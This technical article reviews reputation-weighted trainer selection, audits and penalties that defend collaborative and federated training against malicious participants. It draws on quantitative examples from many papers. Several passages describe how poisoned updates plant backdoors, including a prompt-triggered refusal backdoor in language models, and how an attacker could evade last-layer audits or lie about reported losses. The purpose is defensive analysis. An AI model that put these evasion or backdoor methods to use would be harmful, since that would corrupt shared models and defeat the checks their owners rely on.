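# Reputation-weighted trainer selection and multiplicative penalties against malicious participants in collaborative learning

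## Collaborative training, malicious participants and trust weights

Reputation-weighted trainer selection is a defence for machine-learning models that many outside participants train together. The party running the training keeps a trust weight for each participant and assigns work at random in proportion to these weights. It checks a fraction of the returned work and, if it finds a malicious contribution, multiplies the sender's weight by a factor below one, so the sender gets less work from then on. Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2026) describe the scheme most clearly in *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training*, though earlier systems contain several of its parts.

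A *trainer* is a participant that computes updates to the shared model. The *model owner* schedules trainers, checks their work and keeps the weights. There are n trainers, of which f are malicious.

### Training steps and who performs them

A neural network is, for present purposes, a long list of numbers (its parameters), and training consists of adjusting them over and over. In one training step a computer takes a small batch of examples and measures how wrong the model's outputs are on them, a quantity known as the loss. It then works out the gradient, which gives the direction in which changing the parameters would raise the loss fastest, and moves the parameters a little way in the opposite direction. In symbols,

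θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η · ∇L(θ(t); B(t))

where θ(t) stands for the parameters at step t, B(t) for the batch, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient and η for the size of the move. The change from θ(t) to θ(t+1) is the update. It is only a list of numbers as long as the model itself, with no record in it of the examples or the computation that produced it. That is harmless while one organisation does all the steps on its own machines. Once strangers do them, the organisation has to take the numbers on trust or find some way of checking them.

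Federated learning is the best-known form of collaborative training. A central server sends the current model to many participants, called clients, which may be phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains the model on its own data and sends back only the changed parameters. The server averages these updates, commonly in proportion to how much data each client holds, and the average becomes the model for the next round. Private data never leaves its owner, but the server cannot see what data produced an update. Some systems also hide the individual updates. The system in *Fast, Private, and Protected* (Assumpcao and Villas, 2025) is designed to work with secure aggregation, a cryptographic technique that shows the server only the sum of the clients' updates.

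Seddik and colleagues study a different setting, which they call community training. A model owner who is short of computing power delegates the training steps one at a time. At each step, exactly one trainer receives the current parameters, computes the update and returns it, and the next trainer starts from the result. The data is not private, and every trainer knows the training recipe and which batch to use. The owner could therefore check whether a trainer was honest by recomputing its step, but doing this for every step would take so much computation that delegating the work would have little point.

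Real projects do not always fit either description. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with 72 billion parameters that outsiders trained over ordinary internet connections, on about 1.1 trillion tokens (fragments of words). The participants, called peers, could join and leave without approval. The newsletter issue *ImportAI 449* (Import AI, 2026) puts their number at about 20, each with eight Nvidia B200 processors. As in federated learning, many peers trained during the same round and pooled their results. But the system assigned each peer its data, and a validator (a participant that scores the others) tested some of the updates on small samples. An update earned a negative score if it helped the model more on random text than on the text assigned to its sender. This is the builders' own account, but it does show that unvetted strangers have trained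 a model together outside the laboratory.

### What a malicious trainer can do

A trainer poisons the model when it deliberately returns a dishonest result for its training step. It can tamper with the training examples and then train on them normally, which is data poisoning, or alter the update itself, which is model poisoning. *Decoding FL Defenses* (2025) rates an attacker who can alter updates as far stronger than one who tampers with data.

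The crudest attacks aim to make the model worse at everything, and their methods are simple. Xu and Lyu (2021), in *A Reputation Mechanism Is All You Need*, tested attackers that multiplied their gradients by −100 or randomised the sign of every number in them. In an experiment by Assumpcao and Villas, a small network of twelve clients reached about 80% accuracy when all of them were honest. Under plain averaging, one client that sent random noise in place of its gradients completely disrupted training. According to *FL-CLEANER* (2025), a single attack in an unprotected round is often enough to disrupt training, because a model seldom recovers well once training goes wrong.

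A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. On all other inputs, the model performs normally. In an image classifier, the trigger may be a small patch of pixels that makes the model give the attacker's chosen label. In the attack studied in *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), a prompt that contains the trigger makes a language model refuse to answer.

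The usual measure of a backdoor is its *attack success rate*, the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor behaviour appears. *Federated Art Chase* (2026) offers a concrete case. The attackers wanted an image classifier to label any picture carrying their trigger as a doughnut. To measure success, the experimenters took the 4,500 test images that did not show doughnuts, added the trigger to each, and counted how many the model then called doughnuts. A model with no backdoor will also make that mistake now and then, so the figure needs comparing with a background rate from training without an attack. (For a different attack in the same study, one that relied on false labels, the background rate was 3 images in 500.)

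In one run, three malicious clients had put the trigger on 843 of the 12,310 training images. After 50 rounds of ordinary averaging, the attack success rate was 21.87% and the model's accuracy on clean images was 97.34%. With a defensive averaging rule called FLTrust, the attack success rate was 1.76% and clean accuracy was 97.52%. An owner who looked only at accuracy would have seen a difference of 0.18 percentage points. *Decoding FL Defenses* calls targeted attacks, including backdoors, much weaker than attacks on the whole model because they affect only some inputs. That is fair if the harm is lost accuracy, but affecting only some inputs also means that a fall in accuracy gives little warning of these attacks.

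Cutting a trainer's weight affects only its future turns, not updates already in the model, so the cut may come too late against an attacker who can wreck the model with a single update. In *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025) acknowledge this weakness in Gauntlet, the scoring system they later used for the 72-billion-parameter run. A peer could send one update of enormous magnitude before the system had time to mark it down. To prevent this, they rescale all contributions to the same size before combining them, which does not depend on reputation.

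Planting a backdoor tends to take longer. The survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) classifies backdoor attacks as continuous, meaning that the attacker keeps attacking during training. In Seddik and colleagues' model, the attacker must complete a set number of malicious steps before the backdoor works. The scheme makes most sense against this kind of attacker, because an attacker who has to return repeatedly builds up a record that can count against it.

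### The loop, run once by hand

The scheme repeats four moves at every training step.

1. **Select.** The owner draws one trainer at random, with chances in proportion to the trust weights. The malicious trainers' share of the total weight is the *malicious selection probability*, p, which is the chance that the step goes to one of them.
2. **Receive.** The chosen trainer computes an update and sends it back. A malicious trainer may poison it or, if it prefers to lie low, do the step honestly.
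3. **Check.** The owner examines only some of the steps, and the fraction it examines is the *audit rate*, v. A check can go wrong in either direction. The *detection rate*, d, is the chance that a checked malicious update is recognised as malicious, and the *false-alarm rate*, u, is the chance that the owner wrongly judges a checked honest update to be malicious.
4. **Penalise.** If the check finds poison, the owner throws the update away and takes a fixed share of the sender's weight, the *penalty fraction*, S. The new weight is (1 − S) times the old one. With S = 1 the trainer's weight drops to zero, which amounts to exclusion.

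In an example with four trainers, each starts with a weight of 1 and one is malicious. The total weight is 4, so p is 1/4. The draw selects the malicious trainer, which returns a poisoned update. The owner happens to check this step and detects the poison. It discards the update and, with S = 0.2, reduces the trainer's weight from 1 to 0.8.

The total weight is now 3.8, and p has fallen to 0.8/3.8, about 21%. Each honest trainer's chance of selection has risen from 25% to 1/3.8, about 26%, although its weight is unchanged. The malicious trainer's weight fell by a fifth, but its chance of selection fell by a smaller proportion because the total weight fell too.

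That example was favourable to the owner. Seddik and colleagues use v = 0.1 and d = 0.9 in their experiments, so the owner catches a poisoned update with probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and about nine in ten get through. With four equal trainers, the chance that a given step ends in a penalty for the malicious one is 0.25 × 0.09 = 0.0225, even if it poisons every update it sends. The first penalty would then take about 44 steps on average. The example also assumes u = 0, as Seddik and colleagues do throughout. With a false-alarm rate above zero, honest trainers would lose weight too, and p would not fall so neatly.

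### Choosing trainers and weighting their updates

The trust weight in the loop above affects who gets to train, but in much of the federated learning literature a reputation score affects how much an update counts once it has arrived. The two are easy to confuse because papers describe both as reputation-based defences. In an early example of the second kind, Xu and Lyu's server scored each participant by how closely its gradients pointed in the same direction as the combined gradient, used the scores as weights in the average, and permanently removed anyone whose score fell below a threshold.

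Younesi, Kiss and colleagues (2025), in *FLARE*, developed the same idea much further. Their server gives every client a reputation between 0 and 1, starting at 0.5. The score draws on whether the client's updates are consistent with its earlier ones, how far they lie from everyone else's in the same round, and how regularly the client takes part and responds. The server then changes the model by

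Σ R(i) · n(i) · Δ(i) / Σ R(i) · n(i)

where R(i) is client i's reputation, n(i) the number of examples it holds and Δ(i) its update. Of two clients with equal amounts of data, one with a reputation of 0.8 counts twice as much as one with 0.4. Younesi and colleagues call this soft exclusion, and their case for it is that a hard yes-or-no rule throws out honest clients whose data is merely unusual. (Clients with very low reputations do still drop out of the average altogether.) The penalty takes a different form too: FLARE subtracts a fixed amount after suspicious behaviour, where the loop above multiplies.

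A single system can use reputation both to select participants and to weight their contributions. FLARE's algorithm also favours clients with higher reputations when it picks participants for a round. *OpenCLAW-Nexus* (2026) combines the two uses more explicitly. Reputation makes up 0.3 of the score that decides who takes part, and then multiplies each participant's data share in the average. Gauntlet is harder to classify. Any registered peer may compute an update, but in the 2025 run only the 15 top-scoring peers' updates went into the model each round, all with equal weight, so a peer's score affected only whether its update was included.

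Assumpcao and Villas's system contrasts more clearly with FLARE. Every client starts with a reputation of 1. The server uses reputations as weights when it draws the pool of candidates for a round, and multiplies a client's reputation by 0.85 after a round that damages the model, which corresponds to S = 0.15. All clients that train count equally in the averaging, regardless of reputation.

In sequential community training, each step is a single trainer's update, so there is no average to weight and trust weights can only govern selection. Where updates do get averaged, weighting the selection and weighting the average can give an attacker the same overall share of the training but spread it very differently over time. In the example of four trainers, the malicious one's weight has dropped to 0.8. If the weights govern selection, it performs about 21% of the steps, and any of its updates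 that escapes a check enters the model at full strength. An average of 3.75 honest steps then separate one malicious turn from the next, up from 3 before the penalty. If the weights govern averaging, and all four trainers hold the same amount of data, the attacker takes part in every round and supplies about 21% of each average. Seddik and colleagues' defence relies on the honest stretches that selection leaves between malicious turns, because a backdoor fades as honest training continues on top of it.

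## How trust weights set the chance of being scheduled

The proportional rule, by which Seddik and colleagues select trainers, gives trainer i the next step with probability

P(i) = w(i) / (w(1) + w(2) + … + w(n))

To draw a trainer, the owner can lay the weights end to end along a line, pick a random point on it and choose the trainer whose stretch contains that point. One of the malicious trainers gets the step whenever the point lands in any of their stretches, so p does not depend on how their combined weight is divided among them. Ten malicious trainers with weights of 0.5 are together as likely to be chosen as five with weights of 1.

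All weights are equal at the start, so p begins at f/n. In one experiment by Seddik and colleagues, 50 of the 100 trainers are malicious, so p starts at 0.5. The owner keeps the schedule private, so a malicious trainer cannot choose when its turn comes.

As in the earlier example with four trainers, p falls by a smaller proportion than the weights do, and its proportional fall is smallest when malicious trainers already hold most of the weight. If the owner halves the weight of every malicious trainer, p falls from 10% to 5.3%, from 50% to 33%, or from 90% to 82%. The odds, p/(1 − p), halve exactly in each case, for example from 9 to 1 down to 4.5 to 1 when p starts at 90%.

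### Several trainers in one round

Federated systems usually draw several participants for each round. Suppose a round has k places, each draw picks a malicious trainer with probability p, and the draws are close to independent. All k places then go to honest trainers with probability of about (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one malicious trainer takes part is about 1 − (1 − p)^k.

| p | 1 place | 5 places | 10 places | 20 places |
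|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 4.9% | 9.6% | 18.2% |
| 5% | 5% | 22.6% | 40.1% | 64.2% |
| 10% | 10% | 41.0% | 65.1% | 87.8% |
| 20% | 20% | 67.2% | 89.3% | 98.8% |

With 20 places and p at 10%, about seven rounds in eight include at least one attacker. However, each malicious update is weaker, because it counts for only one twentieth of the result in a plain average.

The formula assumes that each draw hardly changes the pool for the next one. In practice, a server does not pick the same participant twice in a round. For 10 places and a pool of 100 equally weighted trainers, 10 of them malicious, the exact chance of drawing at least one malicious trainer is 67.0%, close to the table's 65.1%. The approximation fails when a round selects most of the pool. Assumpcao and Villas' server draws 9 of 12 clients, one of them malicious. While all reputations are equal, the malicious client has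 a 75% chance of being selected, but the formula gives 54%.

Drawing without replacement also weakens the effect of the weights. *Weighted Random Sampling over Data Streams* (2010) gives an example of picking two items from four, three of weight 1 and one of weight 2. If the chance of inclusion were strictly proportional to weight, the heavy item would be in the sample 80% of the time and each light one 40%. Picking one item and then another from those left gives 70% and 43.3% instead, because the heavy item can fill only one place and, once it is picked, the other must go to a light item.

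Drawing trainers without replacement lets a penalised trainer take part more often than its weight alone would suggest. Suppose that three trainers have weight 1 and a fourth, caught poisoning, has weight 0.5. The fourth has a 14.3% chance of being picked in a single draw. If each round takes two trainers, it takes part in 31.4% of rounds, compared with 28.6% under strict proportionality. If each round takes three, it takes part in 54.3%, compared with 42.9%. If each round takes all four, it always takes part, because trust weights can exclude a trainer only when there are more candidates than places.

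The number of places also matters when the server combines updates by a robust rule, such as a median, which tolerates malicious updates as long as they are in the minority. Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, show that a small sample can contain a malicious majority by chance, even when most clients are honest. With p at 10% and 5 independent draws per round, this happens in only 0.9% of rounds, but the chance that it happens at least once in 500 rounds is almost 99%. That chance falls to 1.7% with 15 places, and by Allouah and colleagues' general bound, 25 places are enough to keep it below 1%. Their analysis covers uniform draws, without trust weights. If weighting lowered p to 1%, five places would be enough, because the chance over 500 rounds would be about 0.5%.

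Under the same analysis, success can rarely be guaranteed when one client is drawn at a time. Allouah and colleagues assume that a malicious client can send anything, and that it fully controls the learning process if it is the only client in a round. They can then guarantee success only if every round goes to an honest client. If a tenth of clients are malicious, the chance of that over 100 rounds is 0.003%. Seddik and colleagues still schedule one trainer at a time, but the safety of doing so depends on their assumption of a weaker attack, in which a single poisoned step does little and planting a backdoor takes several.

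### Changing how strongly the weights count

An owner can make selection more or less sensitive to trust by raising each weight to a power, a, before calculating the shares. If 90 of 100 trainers have weight 1 and the other ten are malicious and have weight 0.5, the malicious share is 5.3% under the proportional rule (a = 1). With a = 2, each low weight counts as 0.25 and the share drops to 2.7%. With a = 0.5, each counts as 0.71 and the share rises to 7.3%. With a = 0, the weights have no effect and the malicious trainers' share is 10%, equal to their fraction of all trainers.

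In the multiplicative scheme, raising the exponent a has much the same effect as raising the penalty fraction S. A trainer that starts at 1 and loses a fifth of its weight at each penalty has a weight of 0.8 after one penalty, 0.64 after two and 0.512 after three. Squaring these gives the weights of a trainer that loses 36% each time, so a = 2 with S = 0.2 is the same rule as a = 1 with S = 0.36. The exponent matters more when reputation is calculated in other ways. In *OpenCLAW-Nexus*, for instance, a node's reputation is roughly its proportion of good outcomes, with older outcomes counting for less. Two honest participants may score 0.9 and 0.6 because their data differs. An exponent of 2 raises the ratio between their chances from 1.5 to 2.25, and an exponent of 4 raises it to about 5. As the exponent grows further, the draw approaches always choosing the top scorer.

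With a cooldown, a trainer that has just done a step must sit out the next few draws. This prevents a lone attacker from taking consecutive steps, though two malicious trainers can still follow one another. With a cooldown of four steps, no trainer can do more than a fifth of the work. The drawback is that heavily weighted trainers wait longer, and lightly weighted ones fill in for them. In the example with weights of 1, 1, 1 and 0.5, a cooldown of one step raises the penalised trainer's long-run share of the work from 14.3% to 16.7%.

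### Reputation next to other criteria

Many systems choose participants for speed and usefulness as well as honesty, and reputation then has to compete with the other criteria. *OpenCLAW-Nexus* gives each node the score

0.4 × capability + 0.2 × (1 − load) + 0.1 × (1 − latency) + 0.3 × reputation

where capability measures how well the node's hardware suits the job, load is how busy the node is, and latency is its network delay. The paper does not specify whether the highest scores win the places or the scores set the odds in a draw.

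Suppose all four terms run from 0 to 1. A malicious node with ideal hardware, a load of 0.2, a latency of 0.1 and a reputation of only 0.3 scores 0.74. An honest node with a reputation of 0.9 but middling hardware (0.5), a load of 0.5 and a latency of 0.3 scores 0.64. A scheduler that fills places by rank would choose the malicious node every time the two compete.

With the reputations that the system produced in testing, an unreliable node could easily match an honest node's score by having better hardware. After about 50 rounds, honest nodes had reputations above 0.85 and unreliable ones below 0.40. A reputation gap of 0.45 changes the score by 0.135, which a capability advantage of 0.34 is enough to offset. An attacker that pays for better machines can therefore recover much of the score it loses through bad behaviour.

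The selection experiment in *OpenCLAW-Nexus* selected 100 of 200 nodes per round. A fifth of the nodes were unreliable, each with a 40% chance of submitting incorrect gradients. A round succeeded if it finished in time, collected enough updates, passed a vote and did not reduce accuracy on a public test set. With the full score, 91.9% of rounds succeeded, compared with 71.8% with random selection. Selection on capability alone did 8.8 points worse than the full score, at about 83.1%, so more than half of the improvement over random selection did not require a reputation term. Most of the results come from single runs, so the exact split is uncertain.

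Participation was also fairly even. Over 100 rounds, the average node trained 50 times and the busiest 56 times. The system needs half of its pool in every round, so it has little room to exclude nodes. If the same 56-round ceiling applied with 40 unreliable nodes in the pool, the 160 reliable ones could fill at most 8,960 of the 10,000 places. That would leave at least 1,040 for the unreliable nodes, an average of at least 26 rounds each.

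Assumpcao and Villas separate reputation from usefulness by using two stages. The nine clients drawn by reputation evaluate the current model on their own data and report the loss, and the six with the highest losses train. The idea is that a client whose data the model handles badly has the most to teach it. (One passage in the paper has the server pick the trainers by highest reputation, but the algorithm and the section on client selection both use the loss.)

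Reputation affects only the first stage, and only mildly, because the server draws three quarters of the pool. Suppose the attacker's reputation has fallen to 0.5, the other eleven clients are still at 1, and the server draws clients one at a time. The attacker's chance of being among the nine drawn falls from 75% to 52%. Its reputation would have to drop to about 0.07 for that chance to fall to 10%. At a reputation of 0.5, if its reported loss is average, two thirds of its appearances among the nine lead to training, so it trains in 34% of rounds, down from 50%. It could train more often by reporting a falsely high loss.

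### Concentrated work and newcomers

Selection by trust gives more work to participants with good records, and a stronger preference concentrates the training among fewer people. Suppose half of a group have a reputation of 0.9 and the other half 0.3, perhaps because their data is unusual. If the chance of selection is proportional to reputation, the higher-rated half does 75% of the work. Its share rises to 90% if reputation is raised to the power of 2, and falls to 63% with an exponent of 0.5.

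The harm from concentrating selection on fewer trainers depends on where the data is. In federated learning, if a hospital is rarely selected, the model rarely learns from its patients. In Seddik and colleagues' setting, the trainers share the data, so selecting fewer of them does not narrow what the model learns from. Concentration still gives each trusted trainer more influence, and so more power to do damage if it turns malicious.

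Newcomers are at a disadvantage wherever participants have to earn their reputation. *VARS-FL* (2026), a selection method for clients with unevenly distributed data, multiplies a client's average quality score over a recent window by the logarithm of one plus the number of rounds it has joined. The logarithm is meant to keep frequent participation from dominating, but it still gives veterans a long lead. A client with an average score of 0.6 after 30 rounds ranks above one with a score of 0.9 after 3 rounds. Even if the veteran's score and round count stayed the same, the better client would need 9 rounds in total to overtake it. Because a client with no history has a reputation of zero, *VARS-FL* selects clients uniformly in the opening rounds and afterwards reserves a share of the places for random draws from clients outside the top of the ranking.

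*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Framework with Post-Quantum Secure Aggregation* (2026) uses the same kind of rule with fixed proportions. The server gives 70% of the places to the clients with the highest reputations and fills the other 30% at random from the remaining clients, so that new clients and those recovering from a temporary failure can build up a record.

Known offenders can also get the random places. With 100 clients and 20 places per round, 14 places go to the highest-ranked clients and 6 are drawn at random from the other 86. Each of those 86 has a 7% chance of getting in, however low its reputation. If ten of them are malicious, at least one takes part in 53% of rounds. That is better than the 90% that uniform selection of 20 would give, but further penalties cannot reduce it, because the random draw ignores reputation. Under the proportional rule, further penalties keep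 lowering an attacker's chance of selection. That rule also gives newcomers a good chance if they start at 1, the maximum weight, but a penalised attacker who rejoins under a new name gets the same chance.

*MultirepFL* (2026), a master's thesis from Aalborg University, addresses these problems in a marketplace for federated learning built on the Ethereum blockchain. It argues that a single reputation score mixes up a participant's honesty with its skill at a particular kind of task. A specialist may lose out to participants with better overall scores. An attacker can also build its reputation on easy, low-risk tasks and then use it to get selected for a valuable one, a strategy known as task-hopping. The thesis therefore keeps a Global Integrity Reputation for general honesty and a separate Task Reputation for each type of task. It also adds a Queue Value, meant to give newcomers a real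 chance of selection and to stop the same highly rated participants from getting all the work.

In tests on two standard image datasets, the selection rate of task-hopping attackers on the type of task they were attacking fell from 67.5% to 27%. For free-riders, who try to benefit without contributing useful work, it fell from 75.5% to 26.5%. The thesis also found that specialists got the tasks they were best at more reliably than under a single score. The fall in selection rates fits the idea behind the separate scores, since a good record on easy tasks no longer counts as skill at the valuable ones. It is less informative about the Queue Value, which is meant to let unknown participants in, and it does not measure how much damage attackers did to the model when they were still selected.

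## How malicious updates are detected

Selecting trainers by trust weight helps only if the owner cuts the weights of malicious trainers and not honest ones, which requires a high detection rate d and a low false-alarm rate u. The owner can use several checks, which have different requirements and fail in different ways: repeating a trainer's work, giving the same work to several trainers, testing the model after each round, or looking for updates that differ from the rest.

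### Repeating the step

Where the data is shared, the most direct check is to repeat the trainer's step and compare the results. As *SciCheck* (2026) points out, a few steps from a fixed starting state, with fixed batches, are reproducible apart from small rounding differences. A whole training run cannot be checked this way, because two honest runs from different random starting points end with different, equally valid parameters. Sequential community training suits this check because every step starts from parameters the owner already has.

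Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2025), in *Pots*, proposed a cheaper version called Proof-of-Training-Steps. The trainer returns its new parameters with the recipe it claims to have used, including the data batch, the optimiser and the random seeds. The auditor then takes these steps:

1. It loads the parameters from before the step.
2. It freezes the early layers, so that only the last layer, or the last few, can change.
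3. It runs the step on the declared batch.
4. It measures the distance between its own new weights for those layers and the trainer's (the square root of the summed squared differences).
5. It rejects the update if the distance exceeds a threshold.

A trainer that swapped poisoned examples into the batch will have updated the last layers slightly differently than the correct batch would. Checking those layers takes less computation than repeating the whole training step. A training step runs the batch forward through the model to get the loss, then backward through the layers to get the gradient, and the backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation. The auditor needs the whole forward pass but can stop the backward pass after the last few layers, which leaves about a third of the work. This is consistent with the largest speedup in the paper, a check three times faster than the training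 step for the model Falcon-3-1B.

The experiments used four small language models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, all on one type of graphics processor (GPU). With 10% of a batch poisoned, a backdoor that made the model refuse triggered requests worked 56% of the time in Llama-3.2-1B and 16% of the time in the smallest model, Qwen-2.5-0.5B, compared with 0.1% to 2.5% in cleanly trained models. In three of the four models, 10% poisoning also shifted the last layer enough to stand out. In Llama-3.2-1B, the shift appeared only at 50% poisoning, even though 10% did the most damage in that model. Checking a few more layers made the attack on Llama easier to see. Trainers that secretly ran extra poisoned steps were also easier to catch, since three hidden steps produced more than three times the distance of a single poisoned step.

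All of these results are ratios between an attacker's distance from the auditor and an honest trainer's. The paper gives no detection or false-alarm rate. Seddik and colleagues nevertheless cite this method for the detection rate of 0.9 in their 2026 experiments, so that figure is better treated as an assumption than a measurement.

Their other assumption, that honest trainers never fail a check, is also hard to reconcile with the method, because the auditor sets its threshold at a quantile of the distances that honest runs produce. At the 99th percentile, about 1% of honest steps would fail by construction. A higher threshold would reduce these false alarms but let through more of the updates that are only weakly poisoned.

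An auditor who checks only the last layers could also miss a malicious trainer who runs the step twice, once honestly and once on a poisoned batch. The trainer could return the last layers from the honest run and the early layers from the poisoned one, and the auditor would find nothing wrong. The 2025 experiments covered poisoned batches and hidden steps but not this attack. The owner could sometimes check the early layers too, but the backward pass would then have to run through the whole model, so the check would no longer save computation.

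The method also requires the owner to have the data, which rules out most federated learning. Each check must cover a single step, because the trainer updates the early layers while the auditor keeps them frozen, and the two versions diverge over several steps. The method is poorly suited to LoRA, a popular form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices and leaves the last layer unchanged. It also assumes that the trainer and auditor have identical hardware, which is unlikely in a community of volunteers.

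### Telling poison from rounding

Hardware can affect a computation's result because computers round numbers. In single-precision arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding, but doing the subtraction first gives 1. A GPU adds long lists of numbers in an order that depends on its design. *Hawkeye* (2026) explains that the same computation can therefore give different results on different hardware, or even on the same hardware with different low-level scheduling. An owner who demanded an exact match would reject honest work.

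One solution is to add up the pieces of the gradient in the same order as the original run. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a way to do this when replaying a training step from a large cluster on a single device. Another is to measure how much honest results differ and tolerate that much. Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, replayed honest training on ten types of GPU and recorded how far the gradients differed. They used the spread of these differences, percentile by percentile, as the limit. With a limit set from the first 100 steps, the check wrongly rejected at most 13 of the next 3,000 honest steps (0.433%). A limit reused on a different dataset rejected up to 1.1% of honest intervals, even after they tripled it as a safety margin. These are among the few measured values of u for checks by recomputation.

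Su and colleagues also tested the check against an attacker that knows the limit and adds as much poison as it allows. They selected 100 predictions that were easy to flip and counted how many the attacker changed. No attack succeeded under their own limit. They then tested an older kind of check, which compares weights by a single overall distance, as Proof-of-Training-Steps does. For a 4-billion-parameter language model, no attacks succeeded when each check covered one step, but 13% succeeded when it covered 100 steps and all succeeded when it covered 2,000. For an image classifier, 60% succeeded even when each check covered one step. A change concentrated in a few weights may not show up in a single distance, and the tolerance has to grow as rounding differences build up. The result is a reason to doubt that d would stay at 0.9 against an attacker who knows the threshold, although Su and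 colleagues were testing their own method against a rival.

### What an audit costs

The extra computation from auditing is roughly the audit rate times the computation needed for one check. If the owner checks a tenth of the steps and each check takes 30% as much computation as a step, auditing adds 3%. Seddik and colleagues report 2.76% for their 2026 experiment, or 5.17 seconds on top of 187.37. Su and colleagues' system adds more, 14.3% for auditing 5% of the training, because it repeats the steps in full and a committee of five does the checking.

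As the defence reduces the share of steps that go to malicious trainers, the owner needs more computation to catch each poisoned update. Suppose every malicious update is poisoned, a check takes 0.3 of a step's computation, and the probability d that a check catches a poisoned update is 0.9. If half the steps go to malicious trainers, the owner uses about two thirds of a step's computation on checks per poisoned update caught. If 1% do, it uses about 33 steps' worth, because most of the checked updates are honest.

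Random checks also depend on secrecy, because a trainer that knew which steps the owner would check could poison the others. In Su and colleagues' system, the trainer publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of its intermediate results before a random draw chooses which of them to check. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) instead uses a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a processor that even the machine's operator cannot tamper with. It uses hidden random draws to choose which GPU steps to repeat, and ends the training if a result falls outside the tolerance. It is much slower than the GPU, so its checks have to be infrequent.

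### Giving several trainers the same work

An owner with too little computing power to repeat training steps can have other trainers repeat them. *Randomized Reactive Redundancy for Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Parallelized Learning* (Gupta and Vaidya, 2019) describes such a scheme for training in which many workers compute gradients at the same time. In most rounds, each data point goes to one worker. With probability v, the owner checks the round by sending each data point to f + 1 workers, where f is the maximum number of malicious workers. At least one of the f + 1 must be honest, so if any gradient is wrong, the gradients for that data point will disagree. The owner then sends the disputed data point to f more workers. Most of the 2f + 1 gradients now come from honest workers, so a majority vote recovers the correct gradient and identifies the workers who sent wrong ones. The owner permanently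 excludes those workers, which corresponds to S = 1.

In theory, this check makes no errors, but it requires malicious workers to be fewer than half of the total and honest copies to match. The rounding problem therefore returns if the workers have different hardware. A worker that tampers with probability r in each round escapes detection for t rounds with probability at most (1 − v·r)^t. If it always tampers and v is 0.1, this bound falls below 1% after 44 rounds.

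Gupta and Vaidya measure cost as efficiency, the number of gradients used to update the model divided by the number computed. They show that the expected efficiency is at least

1 − v · 2f/(2f + 1)

With two malicious workers and v = 0.1, this gives 1 − 0.1 × 4/5, or 92%. However, the formula averages the efficiency of individual rounds, which understates the extra computation. Suppose the owner uses 100 gradients per round and checks one round in ten. The nine unchecked rounds need 100 gradients each and the checked round needs 500 at worst, for a total of 1,400. The owner uses 1,000 of these, so the worst-case efficiency over the ten rounds is 71%. This worst case can occur at most twice, because each time the owner finds and removes at least one of the two malicious workers. If all copies agree, the check needs 300 gradients and the efficiency is 83%, which means 20% extra work.

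The gap widens as f grows. With v at 0.1, the formula never gives less than 90%, however many malicious workers there are. But with f = 50, even a check that finds nothing needs 51 copies of every gradient, and the whole job takes six times the computation it would without checks. Replication is therefore practical only when the owner is confident that there are few attackers. Seddik and colleagues' 2026 experiment, with 50 malicious trainers out of 100, falls just outside the scheme's limit.

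Gupta and Vaidya suggest checking workers with low reliability scores more often, which a trust-weighted scheme could easily do too. They also suggest checking more often while the model's loss is high. This makes sense against attacks that spoil the whole model, but a backdoor would barely raise the loss, so it would not trigger extra checks.

### Testing the model after each round

When secure aggregation hides the individual updates, the server can still check the combined model. Assumpcao and Villas use the losses that the nine candidates for each round already report during selection. If their average is more than 1.25 times that of the last approved model, the server discards the new model, restores the approved one, and cuts the reputation of all six clients that trained in that round.

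This adds very little overhead beyond the discarded rounds, but it penalizes honest clients along with the attacker. When the attacker trains, five of the eleven honest clients train with it, so an honest client has about a 45% chance of sharing the penalty. The method works only because the attacker takes part in every bad round it causes, while each honest client takes part in fewer than half of them and regains reputation in good rounds. In the experiments, the attacker's reputation settled at around 0.05, which takes 18 or 19 penalties, each multiplying it by 0.85, if nothing restores it in between. Honest clients stayed at 0.85 or above. The model reached about 80% accuracy, the same as without an attack, whether the attacker sent random noise or reversed its gradients.

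Unlike those two attacks, backdoors are not easy to see in the loss, and Assumpcao and Villas leave them to future work. An attacker could also do damage in small steps. The server compares each model with a recently approved one, so an attacker that raised the loss by 10% per round would never reach the limit, yet the loss would more than double in eight rounds. Honest training in the meantime would work against this increase.

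The losses also come from the clients, who can lie. If eight of the nine report the usual loss, the ninth can get an honest round thrown out by reporting a little over 3.25 times that amount, and all six clients that trained would lose reputation. The ninth client could also hide a real rise in loss of up to 40% by reporting a loss of zero.

### Looking for updates that differ from the rest

A server that can see the individual updates can compare them. Bouchiha and Blanc (2026), in *Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning*, tested several such filters with 20 workers, six of them malicious. Multi-Krum (M-Krum), one of the best known, scores each update by its total distance to its nearest neighbours (12 in this case) and keeps the 13 updates with the lowest scores. FLAME groups similar updates and keeps only the largest group. Bouchiha and Blanc's own method, R2-NNM, first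 blends each update with its neighbours, giving more weight to workers with good reputations, and then selects updates as M-Krum does. For comparison, they included AutoDFL, which ranks updates by how much they improve the model's accuracy and loss.

The table gives results for a dataset of traffic signs spread evenly among the workers. The OMP attack degrades the whole model, and Neurotoxin is a backdoor attack.

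| Method | OMP: detection rate | OMP: false-alarm rate | Neurotoxin: detection rate | Neurotoxin: false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Krum | 99.5% | 7.3% | 96.0% | 25.6% |
| FLAME | 99.5% | 16.4% | 98.4% | 38.2% |
| AutoDFL | 85.2% | 6.4% | 18.3% | 30.8% |
| R2-NNM | 99.5% | 0.2% | 96.0% | 22.9% |

AutoDFL caught most workers that damaged the whole model but fewer than one in five that planted the backdoor, as expected of a test based on performance. The filters that compare updates caught nearly all the attackers in both cases, but in the backdoor test they also rejected between 23% and 38% of honest contributions. These false rejections would be a serious problem if each one reduced a worker's weight by a fifth.

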